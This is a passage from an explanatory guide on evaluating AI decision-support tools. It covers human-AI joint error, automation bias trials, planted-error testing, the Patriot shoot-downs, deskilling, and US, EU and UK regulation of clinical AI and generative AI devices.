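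This is strong evidence that AI-supported reading is no worse than double reading in a programme like Sweden's, but it doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers or deaths. The evidence comes from version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Version 2.1 may well be better, but the score decides how many radiologists read a mammogram, so a clinic that installs it is using a somewhat different system from the one in the trial.

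Few trials are this good. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* cites a review of 39 randomised trials of AI tools, of which 77% had positive results but only about 21% had a low risk of bias. The evidence on outcomes is weaker for sepsis than for breast screening. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government review of sepsis prediction and recognition tools, found no demonstrated effect on adult deaths or length of stay, and rated the strength of the evidence from hospital wards as low. The invented hospital could turn the alert on in a random half of its wards and compare deaths among all patients, so that extra diagnoses of mild sepsis don't distort the result.

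The army can't run such a trial with real attackers, but it can run an exercise in which friendly pilots play the attackers and crews have the aid on a randomly chosen set of flights. The main danger is including too many attacks. Almost every aircraft the real battery sees is civilian, so if half the aircraft in the exercise are hostile, crews will learn to expect an attack more often than they should. The exercise should therefore include long shifts with only civilian aircraft.

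## Testing the human and the system together

Adding a human reviewer can make an accurate system less accurate. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases, and reviewers catch 60% of its errors but also overturn 5% of its correct outputs. The missed errors leave 4% of cases wrong, and the overturned outputs add another 4.5% (5% of 90%). The joint error rate is 8.5%, slightly better than the system alone. If reviewers under time pressure catch only 40% of the errors, the joint error rate rises to 10.5%, which is worse than having no review.

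In general, if the system's error rate is e, reviewers catch a share c of its errors, and they overturn a share w of its correct outputs:

joint error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review reduces errors only if the system's error rate, e, is greater than w / (c + w), where c is the share of the system's errors that reviewers correct and w is the share of its correct outputs that they change to wrong ones. With c at 60% and w at 5%, that threshold is about 7.7%. If the supplier improved the system until it was wrong in 1% of cases, and the reviewers behaved as before, the joint error rate would be about 5.4%, more than five times the system's own. Evaluators therefore need to test the system and reviewers together again after the system improves a lot, as well as after it gets worse.

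The formula counts all errors equally, which is wrong for the identification aid. The aid mislabels about two of the 2,000 civilian aircraft that pass each year as "hostile". An officer who catches 60% of these errors prevents 1.2 wrongful firings a year. But if the officer also overrules the "civilian" label for one civilian aircraft in 1,000 and fires, that causes two more a year. Evaluators have to measure the catch rate and the wrongful overrides separately for each label.

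### How often people catch wrong outputs

A good system makes few errors, so researchers often insert some deliberately to see how people respond. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate outputs critically.

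For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those three cases were about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the drop was probably larger among doctors who read the wrong advice.

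ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so a more accurate model would not necessarily change the result. A bigger limitation is that every doctor had access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. In a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice lowered their accuracy well below what they achieved without help, which suggests that flawed advice is worse.

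*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that a model made by itself. The researchers asked 46 doctors dermatology questions, then showed them a language model's answer with the passages it cited, and let them revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, and in 17 of these the doctor abandoned the correct answer. Doctors did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the model, but in only two of the other 25. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

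An older experiment, recounted in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

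Real readings with a good system can go much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings. The AI showed a wrong prediction in 120 of them, and adopting it harmed the pathologist's accuracy in only 12. Across all readings, 477 went from wrong to right with the AI, while 32 lost accuracy. The 10% harm rate is not directly comparable with the 17 in 48 that Chanda and colleagues found, because the 120 include cases that pathologists would have got wrong anyway. Pathologists can also look at the tissue themselves, which may make a wrong prediction easier to reject than a wrong answer to an exam question. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly argues that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to check.

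These results show that no single catch rate applies to "doctors using AI". According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most of the randomised evidence on language models comes from written cases. So the hospital would have to measure the catch rate for its own nurses using its own alert.

### When people ignore correct outputs

Reviewers can also do harm by disregarding a system that is right. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a program that monitors emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher when a call suggests that someone's heart has stopped. Early recognition lets the dispatcher tell the caller how to start resuscitation. The program ran on calls in both groups, but the researchers hid its alerts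 from dispatchers in the control group.

Among calls that the program had correctly flagged, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%), and those who did not see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Dispatchers who saw the alert were also no faster, even though it came about 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest. If they had acted on every alert, they would have recognised the 22 arrests they missed.

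The dispatchers had some reason for doubt, because 82% of the alerts were false. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that acting on every alert would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests and send 1,519 more ambulances on emergency calls, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. That may be worthwhile for a condition that kills within minutes, but the dispatchers learned from experience that the next alert was probably wrong. The sepsis alert has the same problem, since about 70% of its alarms are false.

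The trial shows that a program can detect more cases than people do (85.0% of all arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers) without improving their decisions by anything close to that margin. It does not show that the alerts were useless. The 95% confidence interval for their effect runs from about two points worse to seven points better, and dispatchers without alerts already recognised so many of the flagged arrests that the largest possible gain was 9.5 points.

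Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most work with capable language models. The average also covers very different tasks, so it gives a reason to test a particular pair but doesn't predict how that pair will do.

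### The Patriot shoot-downs

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that US Patriot missile units in the 2003 Iraq war engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, at least eight of them successfully. But the units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, so almost one in five of these 11 targets was friendly.

One was the British Tornado jet discussed earlier. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004) says the battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, partly because the criteria for classifying such missiles were broad. The other was a US fighter that a battery mistook for a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it.

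The board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation would be fatal. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the 30 days in which nine missiles arrived, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. The software and the crews could both have done very well in a test based on heavy missile attacks without showing how they would perform among so many friendly aircraft.

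Automation bias alone does not explain the deaths. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The batteries also had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. The board said there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The British inquiry also named crew training as a factor, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003*.

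The board recommended giving operators more control, along with new displays, software and training. More control would have helped little without better information, which the board also wanted.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment resembling the work of such crews. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy after seven or ten seconds, then showed most of them advice from a supposed AI or human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20% of the time, those with a little more 25%, and those with the most 16%.

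Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the rates combine changes to right and wrong answers, so a higher rate is not necessarily worse. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers on five practice identifications, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to take advice. Trained officers may behave differently, so the army should test its own officers.

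### Running a planted-error test

A test of the pair needs the people who will use the system, the workload and time limits they will have, and outputs that are wrong in known ways. For the two invented systems, it could look like this:

| | Sepsis alert | Identification aid |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Ward nurses, including night staff | Officers who command a battery |
| Workload | Eight simulated patients per nurse, with normal interruptions | Up to 40 tracks, with radio traffic |
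| Time limit | 30 minutes to examine a flagged patient | 40 seconds per decision |
| Planted errors | No warning for a patient developing sepsis, or a warning for one who is not | An airliner labelled "hostile", or an attacker labelled "civilian" |
| Catch rate | Share of these patients the nurse handles correctly anyway | Share of these aircraft the officer handles correctly anyway |
| Wrongful overrides | Share of correct warnings the nurse dismisses | Share of correct labels the officer rejects |
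| Decision time | From warning to examination | From label to decision |

Evaluators should plant errors only in simulations, because hiding a warning about a real patient could delay treatment. Where possible, they should use mistakes the system made in earlier tests, because invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

Participants should do some cases with the system and some without it, in random order. Evaluators can then compare the error rates of the person alone, the system alone, and the two together on the same cases. Without the unaided cases, evaluators cannot tell whether a wrong output misled someone or the person would have made the same mistake alone. For example, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion,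 but some trainees may have reached that answer by themselves.

Deciding how many errors to plant is harder. Three of the six recommendations in the trial in Pakistan were wrong, which might make a doctor suspicious, while the lung AI was wrong in 2.3% of readings. People who meet errors often may look for them more carefully, so a test with many errors could overstate the catch rate in real use. The army could run the test at two error rates and see whether officers catch a smaller share when errors are rarer. With ten planted errors per officer and 40 seconds per track, a test with one error in every ten tracks takes just over an hour, and one with an error in every 50 takes about five and a half. If officers catch 70% of errors in the first test and 50% in the second, the army should expect them to catch less than 50% with an aid that errs once in 1,000 tracks.

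Evaluators also need to test enough people, because one person's decisions resemble one another. Suppose 20 officers face ten planted errors each and catch 120 of the 200. If the correlation within each officer's results is 0.1, the 200 decisions provide about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the 60% catch rate runs from about 50% to 69%. Testing 40 officers with five errors each would narrow the interval slightly and show more about how much officers differ.

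Telling participants how many errors to expect would spoil the test. Chanda and colleagues described their study to participants as an evaluation of a decision-support tool and did not mention that some answers were wrong. A hospital could tell nurses that the alert sometimes errs, as they would learn in normal training, and explain the planted errors afterwards. It should also promise not to use the results to discipline anyone, or nurses will check every warning far more carefully than they would on the ward.

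Once the alert is live, the trial that turns it on in a random half of the wards can also measure its effect on decisions without planted errors. To do this, the hospital must run the alert silently in the other half, as in Copenhagen. A deployer cannot rely on regulators to require such tests. The US Food and Drug Administration has even removed automation bias from its guidance on decision support, as the next section explains.

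### Remedies for over-reliance

Training is the most common proposal, but it is not enough, since doctors in the Pakistan trial still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of it. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may still have helped. The content probably matters more than the hours. The Patriot crews had plenty of training, but it taught them to trust the software. Crews who practise on the aid's real mistakes, and learn afterwards which labels were wrong, would at least know what those mistakes look like. Testing crews with planted errors before and after this training would show whether it helps.

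**Showing uncertainty** has some support from a trial in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The trial repeated the basic design with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a score and a traffic light rating the recommendation's accuracy. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

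The traffic light showed the average rating of three other language models, not ChatGPT's own confidence, so the doctors were in effect getting a second opinion. Other models may easily spot planted errors but make many of the same real errors as ChatGPT. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure. It is good evidence that an independent warning helps, but weak evidence for displaying a system's own confidence. A light based on that confidence would have stayed green for the Air Force program that was 90% confident but 25% accurate.

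**Explanations** have the weakest case. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In Chanda and colleagues' study, citations seem to have made the problem worse. Doctors rejected nearly all wrong answers that appeared to lack support, but they could not reliably tell a passage on the right subject from one that proved the answer. An explanation that only makes outputs more persuasive also does so when they are wrong, so explanations are useful when they give the user something to check quickly, such as the age of the blood results behind a sepsis score.

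**Recording a judgement before seeing the output** is meant to stop people from anchoring on the system's answer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this with showing the AI's analysis first, in a trial with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 85% if they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% if they wrote their own first, and 75% using conventional resources. The overall difference between the two orders was not significant, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 points better on final diagnoses and next steps.

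This result isn't conclusive, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI was usually right. Under those conditions, any arrangement that makes people follow the AI more closely will look good. The doctor's answers could also influence the AI's. In a sample of cases where doctors went first and gave the AI their answers, its supposedly independent list included all three of their diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore also has to hide the doctor's diagnoses from the AI.

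In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors also recorded an answer first, yet they abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers. Recording a judgement therefore doesn't prevent over-reliance, but it lets evaluators see who changed a right answer to a wrong one, so it is well worth doing in tests. In live use it takes time, and an officer with 40 seconds may not have enough.

For both invented systems, it seems better to start by giving users a quick check that does not depend on the system. The army could give the officer a direct feed from a second radar, and the hospital could have nurses measure the patient's breathing rate again before calling a doctor. Reducing false alarms comes next. Training and an independent uncertainty warning are worth adding, but the army and the hospital should rely on them only as far as a test with planted errors shows that they help users catch a larger share of those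 errors.

### Loss of skill

A catch rate measured before deployment may not last, because people can lose the skills they need to notice errors. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find bowel growths during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

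The study compared two periods without a control group, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a report on a Norwegian trial, describes the evidence on whether AI improves or erodes doctors' skills as still scarce. A single study of one task is not enough to predict whether nurses or air-defence crews will lose skills, but it justifies checking whether they do.

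When the sepsis alert is off, nurses rely on such skills to score patients by hand. The alert may be off more often than the hospital expects. In Copenhagen, the program processed only 75% of calls because of downtime. If the sepsis alert were off for a quarter of the year, about 250 patients would develop sepsis while it was off. Nurses who find 60% of cases by hand would catch 150 of them, but only 120 if their detection rate had slipped to 48%.

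The hospital should therefore use simulated patients to test how well nurses do without the alert before it goes live, then repeat the test after six months and every year after that. If the results fall, the hospital can schedule regular shifts of manual scoring. The battery could have crews identify aircraft without the aid on one training day in four, and end some of those days with a planted-error test to check whether the catch rate has fallen.

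## What medical regulators require

Before selling the sepsis alert to a US hospital, its developer has to find out whether it is legally a medical device. If it is, the FDA decides how much evidence the software needs; otherwise, the hospital may be the only body that checks it.

### When decision support is exempt

In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The agency interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

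1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

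The sepsis alert probably meets the first two criteria. The FDA treats a single blood result as medical information and continuous readings as a pattern. Vital signs taken every four hours fall between the two, though the agency counts hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern. The alert would also fail the first criterion if the hospital connected it to bedside monitors.

The sepsis alert fails the other two criteria. The FDA lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a health professional as an example of a device. The alert fails criterion 3 because it is a specific diagnostic output or directive. It fails criterion 4 because it supports an urgent decision, and the FDA considers professionals unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation in such cases.

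The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. According to the National Law Review, the agency issued the revision without asking for public comment. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics had argued the previous version, from 2022, imposed conditions Congress had not written into the law.

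One change concerns automation bias. Under the 2022 version, the FDA considered automation and time pressure when deciding whether software merely supported a professional (criterion 3). JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the agency removed both factors from criterion 3, and concludes that software can now do more without becoming a device. But both factors remain under criterion 4, and the FDA still warns there that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. Since software must meet all four criteria, the removal makes no difference to the sepsis alert. The law firm Cooley calls the updates "incremental" in the title of its *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), which seems fair for urgent alarms.

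The revision matters more for software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy can cover a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

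A developer might therefore try to avoid regulation by removing the sepsis alert's alarm and instead giving doctors a list of possible diagnoses to consider on the morning round, along with the readings behind each one. That version might well be exempt. If night staff then started checking the list for early signs of sepsis, they would be using it as a sepsis alert that no regulator had reviewed.

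Software can also fail criterion 4 when the decision is not urgent. In another of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites but does not adequately disclose which inputs it uses, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or what each recommendation was based on. The program is a device because a doctor could not review how it reached its recommendations.

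The criterion depends on what the developer intends users to be able to review, and the FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that users can review it. A test with deliberately planted errors would be a good choice, because if doctors accept most of the wrong recommendations, it is hard to argue that they are reviewing the basis for them.

### Routes to market

A device that needs FDA review usually takes one of three routes:

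| Route | Which devices use it | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Those with a suitable predecessor already legally on the market | Substantial equivalence: the same intended use, and evidence that any technical differences leave the device as safe and effective as its predecessor |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given the general rules and any special requirements for that kind of device |
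| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness from the device's own evidence, normally including clinical studies |

Many 510(k) applications rely on laboratory or software tests, or on stored patient data. A De Novo application for diagnostic software usually needs clinical data, because there is no predecessor to compare it with. Once the FDA grants the application, later developers can use that device as their predecessor and take the 510(k) route.

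Sepsis software already has such a predecessor. In April 2024, the FDA granted a De Novo request for Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the US company Prenosis. That product is for patients whose doctors suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, whereas the invented alert covers every adult on the general wards. This could be a different intended use, in which case the developer would need its own De Novo request.

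The difference also matters clinically because the first Epic model did little better than guessing when researchers used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Comparing the alert with a product used after that point would therefore provide little evidence about whether the alert can warn nurses early.

### Few devices have shown that patients do better

None of these routes always requires a trial that measures whether patients live longer or recover faster. Researchers reported in 2026 that only three of more than 1,300 AI devices authorised by the FDA had been tested for their effect on patient outcomes.

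The other devices may still be useful. One defence is that many have established predecessors. If doctors already know how to use a measurement of heart function, the maker of software that produces it faster may only need to show that the software is accurate. A large trial for every such product would be expensive and might reveal nothing new.

However, the defence depends on how good the evidence for the predecessor is. A 510(k) device may be cleared by comparison with another 510(k) device, and it is possible that no manufacturer in the chain has measured patient outcomes. Small losses can also add up. If each new product were two percentage points less sensitive than the last, and the FDA accepted each difference, the fifth successor would be ten points less sensitive than the original.

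The defence is weak for sepsis alerts, because the US government review discussed earlier found no demonstrated effect of sepsis prediction tools on adult deaths. There is therefore no proven benefit that a new product could be assumed to share. The Swedish mammography trial shows that developers and health services can measure outcomes when they think the question is important enough. It seems reasonable to accept accuracy data for a faster version of a useful measurement, but to require outcome data for an alert that changes which patients nurses see first.

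### Generative AI and the FDA's two axes

Generative AI imitates the data it has learned from to produce new text, images, audio or video. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses it in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps firms through FDA review, cites at least a partial exception called UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025. UpDoc holds a conversation with the user, but a fixed protocol makes the decisions.

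On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions on how to regulate less restricted products. The FDA stresses on its web page that the paper is not guidance and sets no expectations for evidence. The paper leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

The FDA proposes to grade each function of a product on two axes. The first is what the function does, from giving information that does not direct anyone, to giving information that directs an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics gives some examples from the FDA's paper. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to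 go to an emergency department is high risk, although both functions only give information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The hospital's chatbot could occupy several places on this grid:

| What the chatbot does | Activity | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what a lactate test measures | Non-directive information | Limited |
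| Advises a nurse that a patient can wait for the doctor | Action-directing information | Severe |
| Prepares an antibiotic order for a doctor to approve | Action under supervision | Severe |
| Orders the antibiotic by itself | Autonomous action | Severe |

A conversation could move from the first row to the second within a few messages, so the FDA would assess realistic conversations instead of isolated replies. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive. The agency would also count harm from both too little and too much caution, because a chatbot that sends everyone to an emergency department is unsafe too.

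Risk also depends on the user. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the same output may carry a different risk when used by a patient rather than a professional, or by a generalist rather than a specialist. A measurement can be risky even if it doesn't tell anyone what to do, because the user may have no way to check it.

Developers cannot yet tell from the grid what they must do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not specified what evidence it would want for each region or how the grid relates to its three existing device classes. The FDA also has not said which generative functions count as devices.

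RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with competing advice. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) says they came from patients and healthcare providers as well as companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It fears that developers will design around the boundaries if a small change in description leads to much heavier requirements. The concern is reasonable, since a supplier of the identification aid would have the same incentive under the military standard.

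The Chamber also objects to treating a function as riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. But the severity axis already separates those two tools, and the British experiment described earlier gives good reason to start from a higher risk for patients. In that experiment, people using language models identified a relevant condition far less often than the models did alone. A developer could earn a lower risk grade by testing its product with patients.

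### Examining software like a doctor

Nobody can test every question a user might type. The FDA compares this problem to licensing doctors, who take exams on a sample of what they need to know and then practise under supervision. It is considering an approach with two stages before a product goes on sale.

The first is benchmarking, which tests the finished product without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a developer would use those that fit the product's use and risk:

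- **Safety:** recognising emergencies, staying within scope, and admitting uncertainty.
- **Clinical proficiency:** medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as doses, and clear communication.
- **Generalisability:** consistent answers when users repeat or rephrase a question, and good performance across groups of patients.
- **Agentic conduct:** safe planning and use of tools, for products that carry out several steps by themselves.

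The product would fail on scope if a user could manipulate it into giving advice outside its intended use, or if it refused too many legitimate requests. The FDA wants developers to test the product as configured for real use, not just the foundation model (a general model that other companies build products on). The agency also recognises that training data may include public tests. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA is asking whether independent bodies could keep sets of unpublished cases.

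The second stage is clinical confirmation, which has five possible forms. In increasing order of rigour, they are:

1. Tests on stored inputs from real patients.
2. Shadow deployment, another name for a silent trial.
3. Conversations with actors trained to play patients.
4. Clinicians' assessment of the product's work on real cases.
5. A prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Not every product would need the last of these. The FDA acknowledges that evaluators may need to test the human and the AI together. For the hospital's chatbot, that would mean adding a planted-error test after a silent trial.

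Whether a product passes could depend on what it is compared with. One option is the median clinician. A chatbot that matched the median would still do worse than half of clinicians, so patients at a hospital with unusually good doctors could get worse care. Another option is the care patients would get without the product, such as a delayed specialist review or no review. The same chatbot might improve care in a remote clinic at night but worsen it on a ward with a specialist present. Any passing result therefore has to specify the settings where the comparison applies.

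The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it suggests that a product has general, human-like ability, and would rather test specific clinical tasks. The objection is valid, since doctors who pass an exam have usually had years of practice with patients, while a language model can answer exam questions well and still fail its users. In practice, the two positions are closer than they seem, because the FDA would choose the elements to suit the intended use, and several of them are specific tasks.

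### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA's most consequential question is whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks in exchange for closer monitoring once a product is on sale. The agency suggests that developers could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations, and analysts could look for drift in the patients, data or model.

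Innolitics argues strongly for the trade. A study before sale covers one version of the model and one group of patients, and its cost can bankrupt a company with no revenue yet. Monitoring continues as the model changes and can find failures nobody predicted. Innolitics is not neutral, since it sells services to developers and the article's author proposed this trade to the FDA in 2024, but its point about changing models is a good one.

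Monitoring finds failures after they have reached patients, and reviewers who check only a small sample can take months to find rare ones. Suppose nurses have 10,000 conversations a month with the chatbot, and one in 1,000 contains dangerous advice. If clinicians review 200 random conversations each month, there is an 18% chance that at least one is dangerous. On average, they would take about five and a half months to find the first, by which time nurses would have received around 55 pieces of dangerous advice. To have a 95% chance of finding one within a month, the clinicians would need to review about 3,000 conversations, and they would still have to recognise the advice as dangerous.

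The trade therefore suits functions whose errors do little harm or are easy to notice. It is much less suitable for a chatbot that advises on sepsis, because its errors can kill patients without being noticed. Such a product should be studied before release as well as monitored afterward.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA is asking how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. The American Hospital Association had already raised concerns about the cost of monitoring in comments on AI devices more generally. According to 24x7, it urged the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and address the lack of resources and infrastructure. If the FDA accepts less evidence from developers without requiring them to pay for monitoring, much of the cost could shift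 to hospitals.

A developer may not know that its product has changed, because the supplier of its foundation model can update the model. The FDA is considering pre-agreed plans for some changes. It has also suggested a voluntary confidential file where suppliers would describe a model's training data and known failures in healthcare, and commit to giving notice of updates. Developers could refer to the file in their applications but would still have to prove that their own products work. Suppliers have little reason to volunteer this information unless customers insist, so developers should require notice of updates in their contracts.

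New rules may be a long way off. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. Congress could act separately. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate health committee. The bill would define which AI products fall under the FDA and which under the government's health IT office, and would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. The committee is taking comments until 1 December 2026.

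### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that helps doctors make decisions about individual patients is generally a device. The regulation has no equivalent of the US exemption for recommendations that a professional can review. EU guidance grades such software using a version of the 2014 IMDRF table, which would probably put the sepsis alert in class IIb, the second highest of four. A notified body, which is an independent certification organisation, would then have to assess it.

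The developer also has to carry out a clinical evaluation. For software, this must show that the output is linked to the condition, that the software processes its inputs correctly, and that the results are useful for the intended patients and users. For the sepsis alert, published research on vital signs and infection could be enough to show the link to the condition. Showing that the results are useful would require data from wards like those where nurses will use the alert.

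Developers can use data from an equivalent device if they have enough access to that data and can show that the two devices are clinically and technically similar. They must also keep updating the evaluation after the product goes on sale. The European process is therefore more explicit about clinical evidence than a 510(k), but neither requires a randomised trial for every product. The EU AI Act adds further duties.

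Since 2024, the UK's MHRA has run the AI Airlock, a programme in which developers work with the regulator on evidence problems that existing rules do not resolve. The note-drafting tool TORTUS, discussed earlier, is one of the products included. The programme is useful mainly because it lets the MHRA see where its requirements are unclear or impractical before it writes new ones. Taking part does not amount to approval, and a hospital should not treat it as evidence that a product is safe.

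### What falls to the hospital

FDA authorisation permits a developer to sell the sepsis alert for its intended use, but it does not establish that the alert works on a particular hospital's wards. The hospital has more to check if the software is exempt or its own staff built it, because there may have been no outside review. In the EU, hospitals can make devices for their own patients under lighter rules, but they have to document the design and explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet those patients' needs.

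A hospital buying exempt software can start with the information the FDA recommends that developers provide under criterion 4:

- the intended users and patients
- the required inputs and their quality
- how the developer built and validated the software, including results for different groups of patients
- any missing or unusual data behind a particular recommendation.

Before buying the software, the hospital can require the supplier to disclose which patients it was tested on. Without this information, the hospital cannot judge whether the results apply to its own patients.

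The next step is local validation, which for the sepsis alert means testing it on the hospital's stored records, choosing a threshold and running a silent trial. Copying another hospital's threshold is risky, as the results for Epic's second model showed.

A governance committee can decide which tools need evaluation and whether they have passed. It should include doctors, nurses, data specialists and someone responsible for patient safety, and it needs the authority to refuse a tool or switch it off. It should first list the tools the hospital already uses, since some may have come with the records system and never been evaluated. If the list has 60 tools and the hospital can fully evaluate ten a year, evaluating them in order of purchase could leave a dangerous one unchecked for nearly six years. The committee should therefore begin with the tools that influence urgent decisions.

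In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on this work. They recommend formal governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, ongoing quality checks, confidential reporting of safety problems, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. This gives a committee a reasonable list of responsibilities, but hospitals must decide for themselves whether, for example, a sensitivity of 76% is good enough.

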